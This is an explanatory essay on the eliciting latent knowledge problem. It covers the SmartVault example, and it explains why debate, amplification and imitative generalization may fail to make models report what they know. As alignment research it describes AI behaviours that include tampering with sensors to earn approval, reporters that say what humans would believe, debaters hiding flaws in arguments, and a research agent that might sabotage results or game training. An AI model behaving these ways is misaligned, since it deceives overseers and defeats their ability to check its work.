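# Eliciting Latent Knowledge as a Common Bottleneck of AI Alignment Plans

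## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and what is claimed about it?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train a machine learning model to answer questions according to what it knows, including when no human can check the answer. "Latent" knowledge is information that a model uses internally but that does not appear in its output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group founded by Paul Christiano, named the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes the problem at length and goes through a series of attempts to solve it, all of which fail by the report's own standard.

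ARC presented the report as its first technical publication and called the problem "central to alignment". Part of its case is that some of the best-known proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors would leave ELK unsolved even if everything else about them went well. If that is right, these proposals share a weakness, and work on ELK matters to all of them.

### The SmartVault

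Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators (locks, motors, anything the system can move). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

The core of the AI is a learned model called the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People rate how good forecast footage looks, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast footage gets the best rating. The design is attractive because the owner only has to judge the resulting footage, not understand the plan, so the vault can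 use defences that no human would have thought of.

It is also the weakness, because the ratings depend only on the footage. Under one plan, the doors lock, the thief gives up, and the diamond stays on its pedestal. Under another, the thief leaves with the diamond, and a picture of it covers the lens. The forecast footage is the same for both, so they get the same rating, and nothing in the search favours the plan that protects the diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the report, points out that nobody has outwitted the AI. The system could be able to stop the thief, but training rewarded only good ratings, which a plan that covers the lens also gets.

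Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it. This is partly because a sufficiently clever plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because they dislike the owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. Another option is to refuse to build AI systems that choose plans nobody understands, but if such systems work very well, somebody will probably build them anyway.

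To predict correctly what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense, the predictor "knows" that the footage is false. Any owner understands what it means for a camera to show something other than the room. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an answer that reflects the predictor's own representation of events, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't know how the tampering worked.

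### Two reporters with the same score

A component called the reporter is meant to give these answers in human language by reading the predictor's internal state. It is a second output "head" attached to the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening.

Training a reporter requires questions with known answers. The obvious approach, which ARC uses as its baseline strategy, is to collect situations so simple that people are sure what happened. For instance, a weak AI could run the actuators, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to spot. The developers train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones. This could work because the predictor already represents what is happening, and translating that representation into words may well be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

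However, there is another way to get the easy questions right. To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables and the dependencies between them, which can be used to compute how likely different values of the unseen variables are, given the seen ones. The two nets use different variables. The human's net might contain a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead contain one variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it.

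The reporter that ARC wants, the direct translator, computes each of the human's variables from the predictor's variables. To report where the diamond is, it searches the points in space for the one where the diamond is, then checks which of the human's categories that point belongs to. The reporter that ARC fears, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from that footage, and outputs that conclusion.

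A little notation shows where they differ. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state in some case, and *o(z)* the observations contained in it, meaning the actions and the footage, both recorded and forecast. Let *T* be the translation of *z* into human variables, and *I* the inference that a person would draw from the observations. If *A* reads the answer to a question *q* off a set of human variables, then

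- the direct translator outputs *A(q, T(z))*
- the human simulator outputs *A(q, I(o(z)))*

When a person watching the footage would conclude what the predictor knows, *T(z)* and *I(o(z))* are the same, so the two reporters give the same answers. The baseline strategy chooses training cases with this property so that the labels are trustworthy, but as a result the labels can't be used to distinguish the two reporters.

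Suppose the developers have 10,000 easy cases, all correctly labelled. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so which one comes out of training depends on the leanings of the training procedure, which nobody chose with this question in mind. Now suppose that 100 of the labels repeat a human mistake, say because people took a glass copy for the diamond whenever the light was low. The human simulator makes the same mistake and still matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator correctly reports the glass copy and matches only 9,900. A procedure that minimises error will now favour the human simulator. If someone then steals the diamond without leaving a visible trace, the direct translator will report that it is gone, but the human simulator will report that it is still in the room. The developers could not have foreseen this error from the scores on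 the earlier cases.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set the mistaken labels aside and concentrate on the tie. They see several promising ways to deal with errors, including penalising an answer only where people are confident that some alternative is better, training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking the few data points that have an unusually large influence on the result. They also expect that a training procedure that really favoured the direct translator would tolerate a small number of errors. They estimate that if 10,000 data points were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. The invented example has an error rate of one in 100. Working on the tie first seems reasonable, because it would remain even with perfect labels. But any real set of human judgements would have both problems, so the version on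 paper is simpler than the one in practice.

### Where the problem comes from

The problem was studied before it was called eliciting latent knowledge. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to the things in its model of the world, its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers went on to study the question as "ontology identification". The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, gives the example of programmers who treat carbon atoms as basic when they tell an AI to make diamonds, after which the AI discovers nuclear physics. Diamonds were already the standard example. Yudkowsky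 (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, and picked diamond because it has a crisp physical definition.

ARC credits this earlier work and keeps the term ontology identification for one part of ELK, finding how a model's concepts correspond to human ones. ARC asks for less than MIRI did, because it wants correct answers only to plain questions such as whether the diamond is there. It also ties the problem to models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. ELK is broader than ontology identification because a trained model might run an internal learning or planning process with its own knowledge, which someone would also have to elicit. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved.

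Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* also contains a forerunner of the human simulator. One person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The AI is supposed to learn the concept "strawberry", but "whatever makes her believe it is a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed" fit the button presses just as well. Then she slips on a banana peel and presses the button, labeling a scarf as a strawberry. Only a theory about the button can account for that label, so a single accident is enough to make the wrong concept the better fit. Yudkowsky treats such errors as close to the central problem, whereas ARC, as described above, starts from the case without them.

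John Wentworth approached the problem through human values. *The Pointers Problem* argues that people care mostly about things they infer rather than perceive directly, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. An AI serving those values needs to know what the inferred things correspond to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth calls this "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". He also considers that some human concepts, such as ghosts, may correspond to nothing, a complication that ARC deliberately leaves out.

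Several people described much the same difficulty, which is some evidence that it is not specific to ARC's vault example. I would not put great weight on this, though, because they belonged to one small community and read each other's posts.

### Builder and breaker

ARC works on ELK by playing a kind of game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, specifying how the predictor works inside and how the humans label the data. The builder says what the reporter ought to do in that situation, and the breaker then describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. If the builder can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or far-fetched, the breaker has to find another. Otherwise the builder abandons the strategy and starts again.

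The human simulator is a counterexample to the baseline strategy, so the builder next tries better data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the outcome herself. If a human could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software, she might exploit number 9 while the observers check three others. A reporter that imitates the observers will then get the case wrong, and training will penalise it. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks all 100. The operator can only use tricks that a human can think of, so this reporter agrees with her labels wherever the predictor detects the trick. It will still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

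The builder can also keep the training data unchanged and penalise complicated reporters. A direct translator only has to store how each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so the penalty should favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while the humans see only cell counts and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly, so it is simpler than the translator when the objects are large enough.

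These verdicts use a worst-case standard, so a strategy is defeated if it fails for even one plausible way the model could work inside, however unlikely. Nobody expects a real predictor to be a tidy Bayes net, but it might reason somewhat like one about some things, and a sound method should still work when it does. The standard is meant to guard against methods that depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people. Such a method could work well for years and then fail soon after AI systems gain that ability, with little warning and little time to replace it. Worst-case analysis is also faster, because researchers can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one on a real model.

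Under this standard, a defeat in the game shows only that a strategy is not guaranteed to work. The strategy might still work on every model that anyone ever builds, and the game cannot test whether it would.

The breaker also has constraints, because a wrong answer alone is not enough to show that a strategy fails. The model has to understand the question, which it surely does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the same words. The answer has to be unambiguously wrong. Saying that the diamond is still there qualifies if it has been swapped for a fake, but not if its carbon atoms have been replaced one at a time over many years. The model also has to know that the answer is wrong, which is clearest when it correctly predicts an event's visible effects but answers that the event didn't happen. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition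 of knowledge and rely on human judgement instead, because every strategy so far has failed in a case that leaves little to dispute. They call ELK with these restrictions narrow elicitation, and suspect that it may be all that safety requires.

Finally, a solution to ELK has to perform about as well as the unaligned benchmark, run about as fast, and take only slightly more computation to train. The unaligned benchmark is the powerful system that someone would train without any regard to safety, such as the predictor with no reporter attached. Without these limits, the builder could get around some counterexamples by assuming endless study of the model. In practice, developers would be tempted to skip a safe method that was many times more expensive.

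### Three claims

Eliciting latent knowledge is claimed to be a shared bottleneck for four lines of research. Debate trains two AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In amplification, a human answers hard questions by giving subquestions to AI assistants, a model learns to imitate the result, and the process repeats. Imitative generalization searches for the addition to human knowledge that best helps people predict the data, then lets them use that knowledge. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activations.

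Christiano and colleagues claim in their main text that debate, amplification and imitative generalization are insufficient. Even assuming that every other objection to these methods has an answer, they write, "we believe they still don't address ELK". The main text mentions interpretability only briefly, among the things that optimists hope will work in practice. They discuss it properly in an appendix, where they say that a researcher who can read off what a network represents has in a sense done what ELK requires. But in the hard cases, they argue, the researcher must choose between rival readings of the same network, and a complete rule for choosing would itself be a plausible solution to ELK. So they treat interpretability more as another way of working on ELK than as a plan that leaves it out.

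The difficulty claim is that ELK contains much of what makes alignment hard. ARC sketches a four-step plan for constructing a safe training objective and says that the second step, solving ELK, "contains much of the difficulty of the entire plan". This does not imply that ELK is the hard part of other alignment plans. ARC is more tentative about alignment as a whole, calling ELK "a good candidate" for the subproblem that contains the real substance. It also lists problems that ELK leaves out, including the incoherence of human values and the question of what agency is.

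The sufficiency claim is that a worst-case solution to ELK, combined with imitative generalization, amplification and a way of deferring hard questions of value to wiser future people, might yield a reward that a powerful system could safely maximise. Finding such a training objective is the problem of outer alignment. A system could still behave well in training for reasons of its own and act against its developers later, which is the problem of deceptive alignment. Proponents of the claim expect the same techniques to help with this problem, but they don't claim that ELK would settle it.

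The insufficiency claim can hold while the sufficiency claim fails, because a plan may need a solution to ELK and need several other things just as much. The claims also have different kinds of support. The insufficiency claim rests on counterexamples that a reader can follow and dispute step by step. The difficulty claim is a judgement by three people who had looked at the more obvious hard cases, and the sufficiency claim depends on a sketch that they call rough.

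None of the three has a proof. In computer science, a reduction shows that any solution to one problem would yield a solution to another. Such a result could show, for example, that debate cannot succeed unless ELK has a solution. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal reduction, and it is hard to see how they could have without a formal definition of knowledge. They were not certain that ELK has a solution. Christiano put the chance that one exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

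## Why would debate and amplification leave the problem unsolved?

Debate and amplification are ways for people to supervise answers that they could not produce or check alone. Both break a hard question into easier ones, and those into easier ones still, until a person can judge the smallest pieces directly. Suppose the SmartVault's owner wants to know whether a plan with thousands of steps will leave the diamond in the vault. A decomposition might begin like this:

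- Will the diamond still be in the vault when the plan ends?
  - Does anyone get into the room?
  - Does any device in the plan move the diamond?
  - Does any device in the plan affect what the camera shows?
    - Which devices share a power supply with the camera?
    - Does the plan switch one of them on while the camera is recording?
    - Is the resulting surge strong enough to disturb the picture?

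In amplification, the owner gives the subquestions to AI assistants and works out her answer from their replies. At first the assistants can handle only simple questions. The developers collect many of the answers she reaches with the assistants' help and train a new model to imitate them. That model becomes the assistant in the next round, so she can answer harder questions, and the process repeats. If every question has three subquestions, then after five rounds a single answer from the model stands in for a tree with 3⁵ = 243 questions at the bottom, which nobody ever writes out in full.

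A debate follows one path through such a tree. One AI system argues that the diamond will be safe, and another, the critic, argues that it won't. The critic attacks the claim that no device affects the camera, the argument moves to the power supply and then to the size of the surge, and the owner decides only this last point. The developers reward whichever debater wins it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large software change, another criticises it, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a library is installed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) borrows a comparison with Go, where a single game follows one line of play out of an enormous number but is still evidence of who the better player is.

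In theory, debate could greatly extend human judgement. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, they proved that a judge limited to quick computations can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can solve a problem, the judge has to inspect at most log(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. However, the 2018 proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters will not have.

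ARC's argument does not depend on that weakness, because Christiano and colleagues assume that debate or amplification succeeds in producing AI assistants that honestly describe what they find, as well as their abilities, time and resources allow. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to both methods, and he thought the most severe were those that remain even in this optimistic case.

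### Labels from the person who made the plan

The builder's first improvement on the baseline strategy relies on a trusted operator to label the outcomes of her own plans, without AI assistants. She has an advantage over an observer because she chose her actions for their effect. Similarly, someone who writes a message and encrypts it knows what it says, while an equally clever observer who sees only the encrypted text could need an exponentially long time to find out.

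Her labels still don't expose a reporter that makes the best possible inference within human concepts, as the breaker's reply showed. That reporter agrees with her whenever the predictor has recognised her trick. If she has fooled even the predictor, the direct translator gets the answer wrong too, so it never scores better than that reporter.

The two differ on plans like the transistor attack. A human operator could have found such a plan only by luck, so the reporter in effect simulates an operator who is as surprised as everyone else, and gives the sincere but wrong answer she would have given. Christiano and colleagues concede that luck is not the most likely explanation of such a plan. A careful reasoner might conclude that a more intelligent AI had killed the operator and taken her place. But the training cases include nothing that improbable, so the reporter gets no practice in drawing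 that conclusion. Reporting what the dead operator would have believed would also be hardly better.

### Gradient descent may be cheaper than science

If people lack some of the predictor's knowledge, the obvious remedy is to teach them. ARC uses "doing science" as shorthand for all the ordinary ways people revise their beliefs about the world, including reading, argument and experiment. AI assistants trained by debate or amplification could make this much faster. With their help, an operator could learn the fact about transistors, build a plan around it, and label the result correctly. A reporter that used only the old human concepts would get that case wrong, and training would penalise it.

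The breaker responds by comparing how much computation gradient descent and science need to acquire knowledge. Gradient descent keeps any change to the predictor's weights that reduces its error, whether or not the change corresponds to anything a person could put into words. People who do science, even very fast and with excellent assistants, revise their picture of the world only in steps they understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should produce the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. Science might need less computation for some kinds of knowledge, but the counterexample requires only one important kind for which gradient descent needs much less.

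Their example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. They find it very plausible that training a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. In that case, the best way to "understand" biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people might know nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

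Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, also use AlphaFold to criticize earlier work on debate, which models the AI as a faster computer than the judge. They argue that no physically possible computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of the problems in question, so an AI that appears to solve these problems has probably learned something about which cases the world produces. On their account, the advantage of AI systems over people probably comes less from computing power than from learned facts. They don't discuss ELK, but ARC's cost argument depends on this kind of advantage.

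Suppose, for illustration, that training the predictor takes an amount of compute *C*, and explaining everything it knows in terms people can follow takes 10*C*. A competitive method may use 1.1*C* in total, which leaves 0.1*C* for explanation. Say the predictor knows 1,000 facts that matter to the vault's security. Nine hundred are easy to explain and take 0.0001*C* each, or 0.09*C* altogether. The other hundred take the remaining 9.91*C*, or about 0.1*C* each. After explaining the easy facts, the developers have 0.01*C* left, roughly a tenth of what they need to explain one hard fact.

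The operator and her assistants now produce labels using the 900 facts they know. The direct translator matches these labels, and so does a reporter that makes the best possible inference from the same 900 facts. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the people writing them don't know any facts that the bad reporter lacks. We also can't assume that the hard facts will rarely matter, because the vault's search procedure looks for plans that people will approve. If people can now recognise all tampering that relies on easy facts, they will reject it, and any tampering they still approve will rely on a hard fact.

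The result depends heavily on the budget. A developer willing to use 11*C* could train the predictor and explain all 1,000 facts, and the counterexample would no longer apply. That might even be reasonable for a system that controls something dangerous. ARC's limit on overhead, explained above, rules this out, and ideally ARC wants the overhead to grow more slowly than the resources the model requires. The figure of 10*C* is also calculated as if training the predictor and explaining its knowledge were separate jobs. ARC expects the two to happen side by side in practice, in which case some of the work might serve both. Christiano and colleagues leave these details open because they don't think the counterexample depends on them.

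The difficulty also depends on the kind of knowledge the AI has. People often imagine an AI with alien concepts as one that thinks in terms of a deeper physics than ours. Christiano and colleagues think this is an unusually good candidate for a case where science does better than gradient descent, because physicists have practice working out how a new theory reproduces the old one. They worry more about messy knowledge, such as rules of thumb entangled with particular beliefs, or a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no tidy structure. Examples of messy knowledge are harder to give, because a good example would have to be something people can easily describe.

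Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the builder could legitimately undermine the counterexample by showing that groups of humans doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn. They do not see how the builder would show this. Whenever the builder asks whether people could discover some feature of the world by a given method, the breaker can answer "no", and it is unclear how anyone would catch the breaker in a contradiction. The proof would presumably also have to show that the humans can learn these things with the resources available, because the counterexample is about the resources that learning requires.

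The case against debate and amplification rests on a possibility that no one has refuted, which is enough under ARC's worst-case standard. Whether the efficiency gap between these methods and gradient descent will be large for any model that people actually train is an empirical question. The builder responds with imitative generalization, which lets people adopt the results of gradient descent directly instead of competing with it.

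### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate has a better-known obstacle, one of the limits that ARC's best case assumes away. In *Debate update*, published in December 2020, a year before the ELK report, Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Many of the debates were about physics problems, such as the behaviour of an iceberg or of a ball on a string. New rules could fix the problems found in earlier rounds. For example, a debater who shifted between two meanings of a word could be held to one of them by questioning a copy of that debater who did not know how the argument had since developed. But none of the new rules stopped one dishonest tactic.

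The dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false answer, with a few errors somewhere in it. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

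Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a sensible judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that the test is easy to verify. They worried more about the physics debates, because they found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments there. In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the main answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim holds and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

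An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. If an argument of 1,000 steps contains one error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and the honest critic can only say that every step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. In the physics debates, two honest argument trees had around 30 questions each with less than half of the tree written out. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

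In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could use an exponentially long argument, as long as each step was understandable. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters themselves can verify, which removes much of what the theory had promised. They thought the same limit might apply to amplification, which also relies on large trees of small steps.

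Obfuscation and ELK are easy to confuse, partly because Barnes and Christiano already described their goal as learning anything that a model knows. One way to separate them is to imagine a referee who can instantly point to the mistaken step in any argument. The honest side would then win the debate about RSA-2048 at once. In the vault example, however, there may be no mistaken step. The assistants argue honestly about power supplies, software and sight lines, people can check every step, and all the evidence suggests that the diamond is safe. The argument omits the fact about transistors because explaining it would have taken too much work. Obfuscation needs a dishonest debater, whereas ARC's counterexample works even if every assistant is honest. Eliminating obfuscation would therefore not solve ELK, though a solution to ELK might or might not help debate.

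Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data, and they note that debate checks the first. An experienced expert can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to give an argument that would make a layperson 90% confident, because the expert's trust in certain concepts comes from having seen many cases. A model might likewise know an answer when the only arguments a human could follow are so long, and so unlike the model's own concepts, that the model couldn't find an error in them. The lack of a shared vocabulary then lets a dishonest debater hide a mistake in such an argument.

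### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate that removes the reward for obfuscation. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only states how likely the possible combinations of true and false subclaims are, so he never has to find her mistake. If Alice offers ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, and neither of them can tell which, Bob can reject her conclusion by saying that one of the ten is false and giving each a 90% chance of being true.

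Alice then chooses one subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. This subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, in which she breaks it down further and Bob gives new probabilities. She earns a reward if the new probabilities contradict the old one in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate. In the example with ten subclaims, whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% is off by only a tenth. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth, and she has almost nothing to gain.

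The main theorem makes two assumptions about honest arguments: Alice has an available strategy that answers every subclaim in the decomposition correctly, and the decomposition is stable. A decomposition is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of changing its truth value, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. Suppose a claim holds if most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion instead requires all of ten subclaims to be true, a single error defeats it, and *ρ* is 10.

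With *d* the number of levels in the decomposition, the theorem makes a promise to each side:

- If both assumptions hold for nearly all questions, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on nearly all of them, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most *p*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *p* is the share of questions she answers correctly and *η* is a margin that can be made small by giving Bob more computation.

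The promise to Bob holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable or nobody can evaluate her subclaims. The protocol therefore errs on the side of safety by rejecting delicate arguments, including the correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable because there is no way within the protocol to distinguish true delicate arguments from false ones. They suggest machine-checked proofs instead for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step.

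With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed about 0.0039, while an Alice who is right 80% of the time gets at most 0.0031 plus *η*. Training has to detect a difference of 0.0008, so *η* must be smaller than that, and the bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/*η*². That bound also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him uses the true answers at every step, so no developer could run it. It is still unknown whether ordinary training would find such a Bob. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made the main result wrong. The July 2026 version replaces that definition.

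*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that removes several of these weaknesses. Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and Bob may either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most papers in a field support her, and lists two thirds of them as supporters. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so checking one of her supposed supporters at random will catch her at least a quarter of the time. If she lists only 50 papers out of 99, one false entry could decide the matter, so Bob can object to the argument itself. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1 in 64, whereas a full search with 99 subclaims per level would involve 970,299 endpoints. Honesty is now each player's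 best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question. The earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average, and its Bob had to adapt to the Alice he faced.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box and uses only people's verdicts. Further progress would require assumptions about the structure of human judgement.

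Neither protocol resolves ARC's counterexample, because both use an oracle that stands for human judgement as the ultimate source of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only questions whose correct yes-or-no answer has a proof that can be checked by consulting that oracle. If the camera has been compromised in a way that no such proof could show within the allowed length, the theorem does not cover the question of whether it has been compromised. Running the game anyway could do harm. Suppose the last claim is "the picture is genuine", and Bob, drawing on the predictor's knowledge, gives it a probability of 5%. The human judge sees a perfectly good picture and accepts the claim, so Bob is penalised for the gap between his estimate and the verdict. To avoid that penalty, Bob should predict what the judge will believe, which is how the human simulator behaves.

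### A safety case that depends on debate

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried to work out what debate would contribute to a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper.

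The sketch depends on four claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. Playing it well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. Continued training keeps that fraction small once the agent is in use. And the setting is tolerant enough that a few wrong or harmful actions can't add up to a disaster. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to address them. The sketch also needs evidence that the agent didn't avoid certain strategies during training to keep developers from reinforcing them, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get this evidence reliably. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical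 industries, where engineers use a safety case to manage hazards over a system's whole life.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure. They think judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. Lechner and colleagues give a reason to worry about even a few mistakes. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts, one case at a time. For any number *d* above 1, they construct a problem that the debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes when every verdict is right, but in which *k* wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary learning from labels, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus a term that matters less as *k* grows. Because these problems are specially constructed, the result shows that errors can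 multiply, but not how often they would.

Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges did better with two opposed debaters than with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before the debate, so that debate gets no credit for answers they already knew. It found that people revised mistaken judgements but weaker AI judges did not, which matters for the safety case because the sketch uses a model that simulates human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when a weak judge scores a stronger model's answers, but also cites earlier work in which oversight by debate, like the other methods tested, succeeded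 less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Even a correct verdict may not be enough, because, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out, a debater who states only truths can still influence what else the judge comes to believe by choosing which truths to present and how to frame them.

Experimenters can score a judge only if they know the right answer, so debate experiments can show whether debate helps people use evidence that somebody already understands. That helps assess the problems of obfuscation and ordinary human error, but it provides little evidence about cases where only the model has the relevant knowledge.

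Buhl and colleagues do consider that kind of knowledge among the ways their argument might fail. They write that a model may have picked up latent knowledge as rules of thumb, and that turning it into step-by-step arguments "might require very large argument trees". This is close to ARC's claim that explaining can take far more resources than learning. They also allow that some truths may be knowable only by someone who has seen many examples, and they think this especially plausible in AI research, where good judgement about what to try next is hard to defend by argument. They treat this mainly as a limit on how many questions debate can answer, and they worry more about false claims that debaters can defend convincingly. That ordering is sensible for a research assistant, since an unanswered question about which experiment to run delays the work. In the vault, the two concerns coincide,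 because if no one can argue for the truth that the camera has been compromised, a debater can convincingly defend the false claim that the diamond is safe.

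## Why does imitative generalization lead back to the same problem?

Imitative generalization spares people from having to rediscover what gradient descent has found. A search procedure proposes background knowledge, people make predictions assuming it is true, and the search keeps the knowledge that lets them predict the data best. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed the idea, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explained a simplified version under its current name.

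### Generalising the way a person would

Barnes's example is sorting photos of dogs by breed. In the labelled photos every husky stands on snow, but in a second, unlabelled collection some stand on grass. A network trained on the labelled photos might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that it is any picture with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half. Both rules fit the labelled photos perfectly, but a person who had never heard of huskies would find the first far more believable. Imitative generalization is meant to use that judgement, the human prior, in place of the network's prior.

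With a few hundred photos, a person could study the first collection and then label the second herself. With billions she can't, so the search looks for a text *Z* (a capital, to keep it apart from the predictor's state *z*) that contains the lessons she would have drawn. People judge how plausible *Z* is on its face. They also judge, one example at a time, how probable the known answer *yᵢ* to question *xᵢ* would be if *Z* were true. With *P*_H standing for these human judgements, the search maximises

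log *P*_H(*Z*) + Σᵢ log *P*_H(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *Z*)

A log probability is zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable. Suppose both husky rules have a fit of −50 on the labelled photos, and people give the wolf-like dog rule a log prior of −20 and the white pixels rule −60. The totals are −70 and −110, so the sensible rule scores higher only because of its prior.

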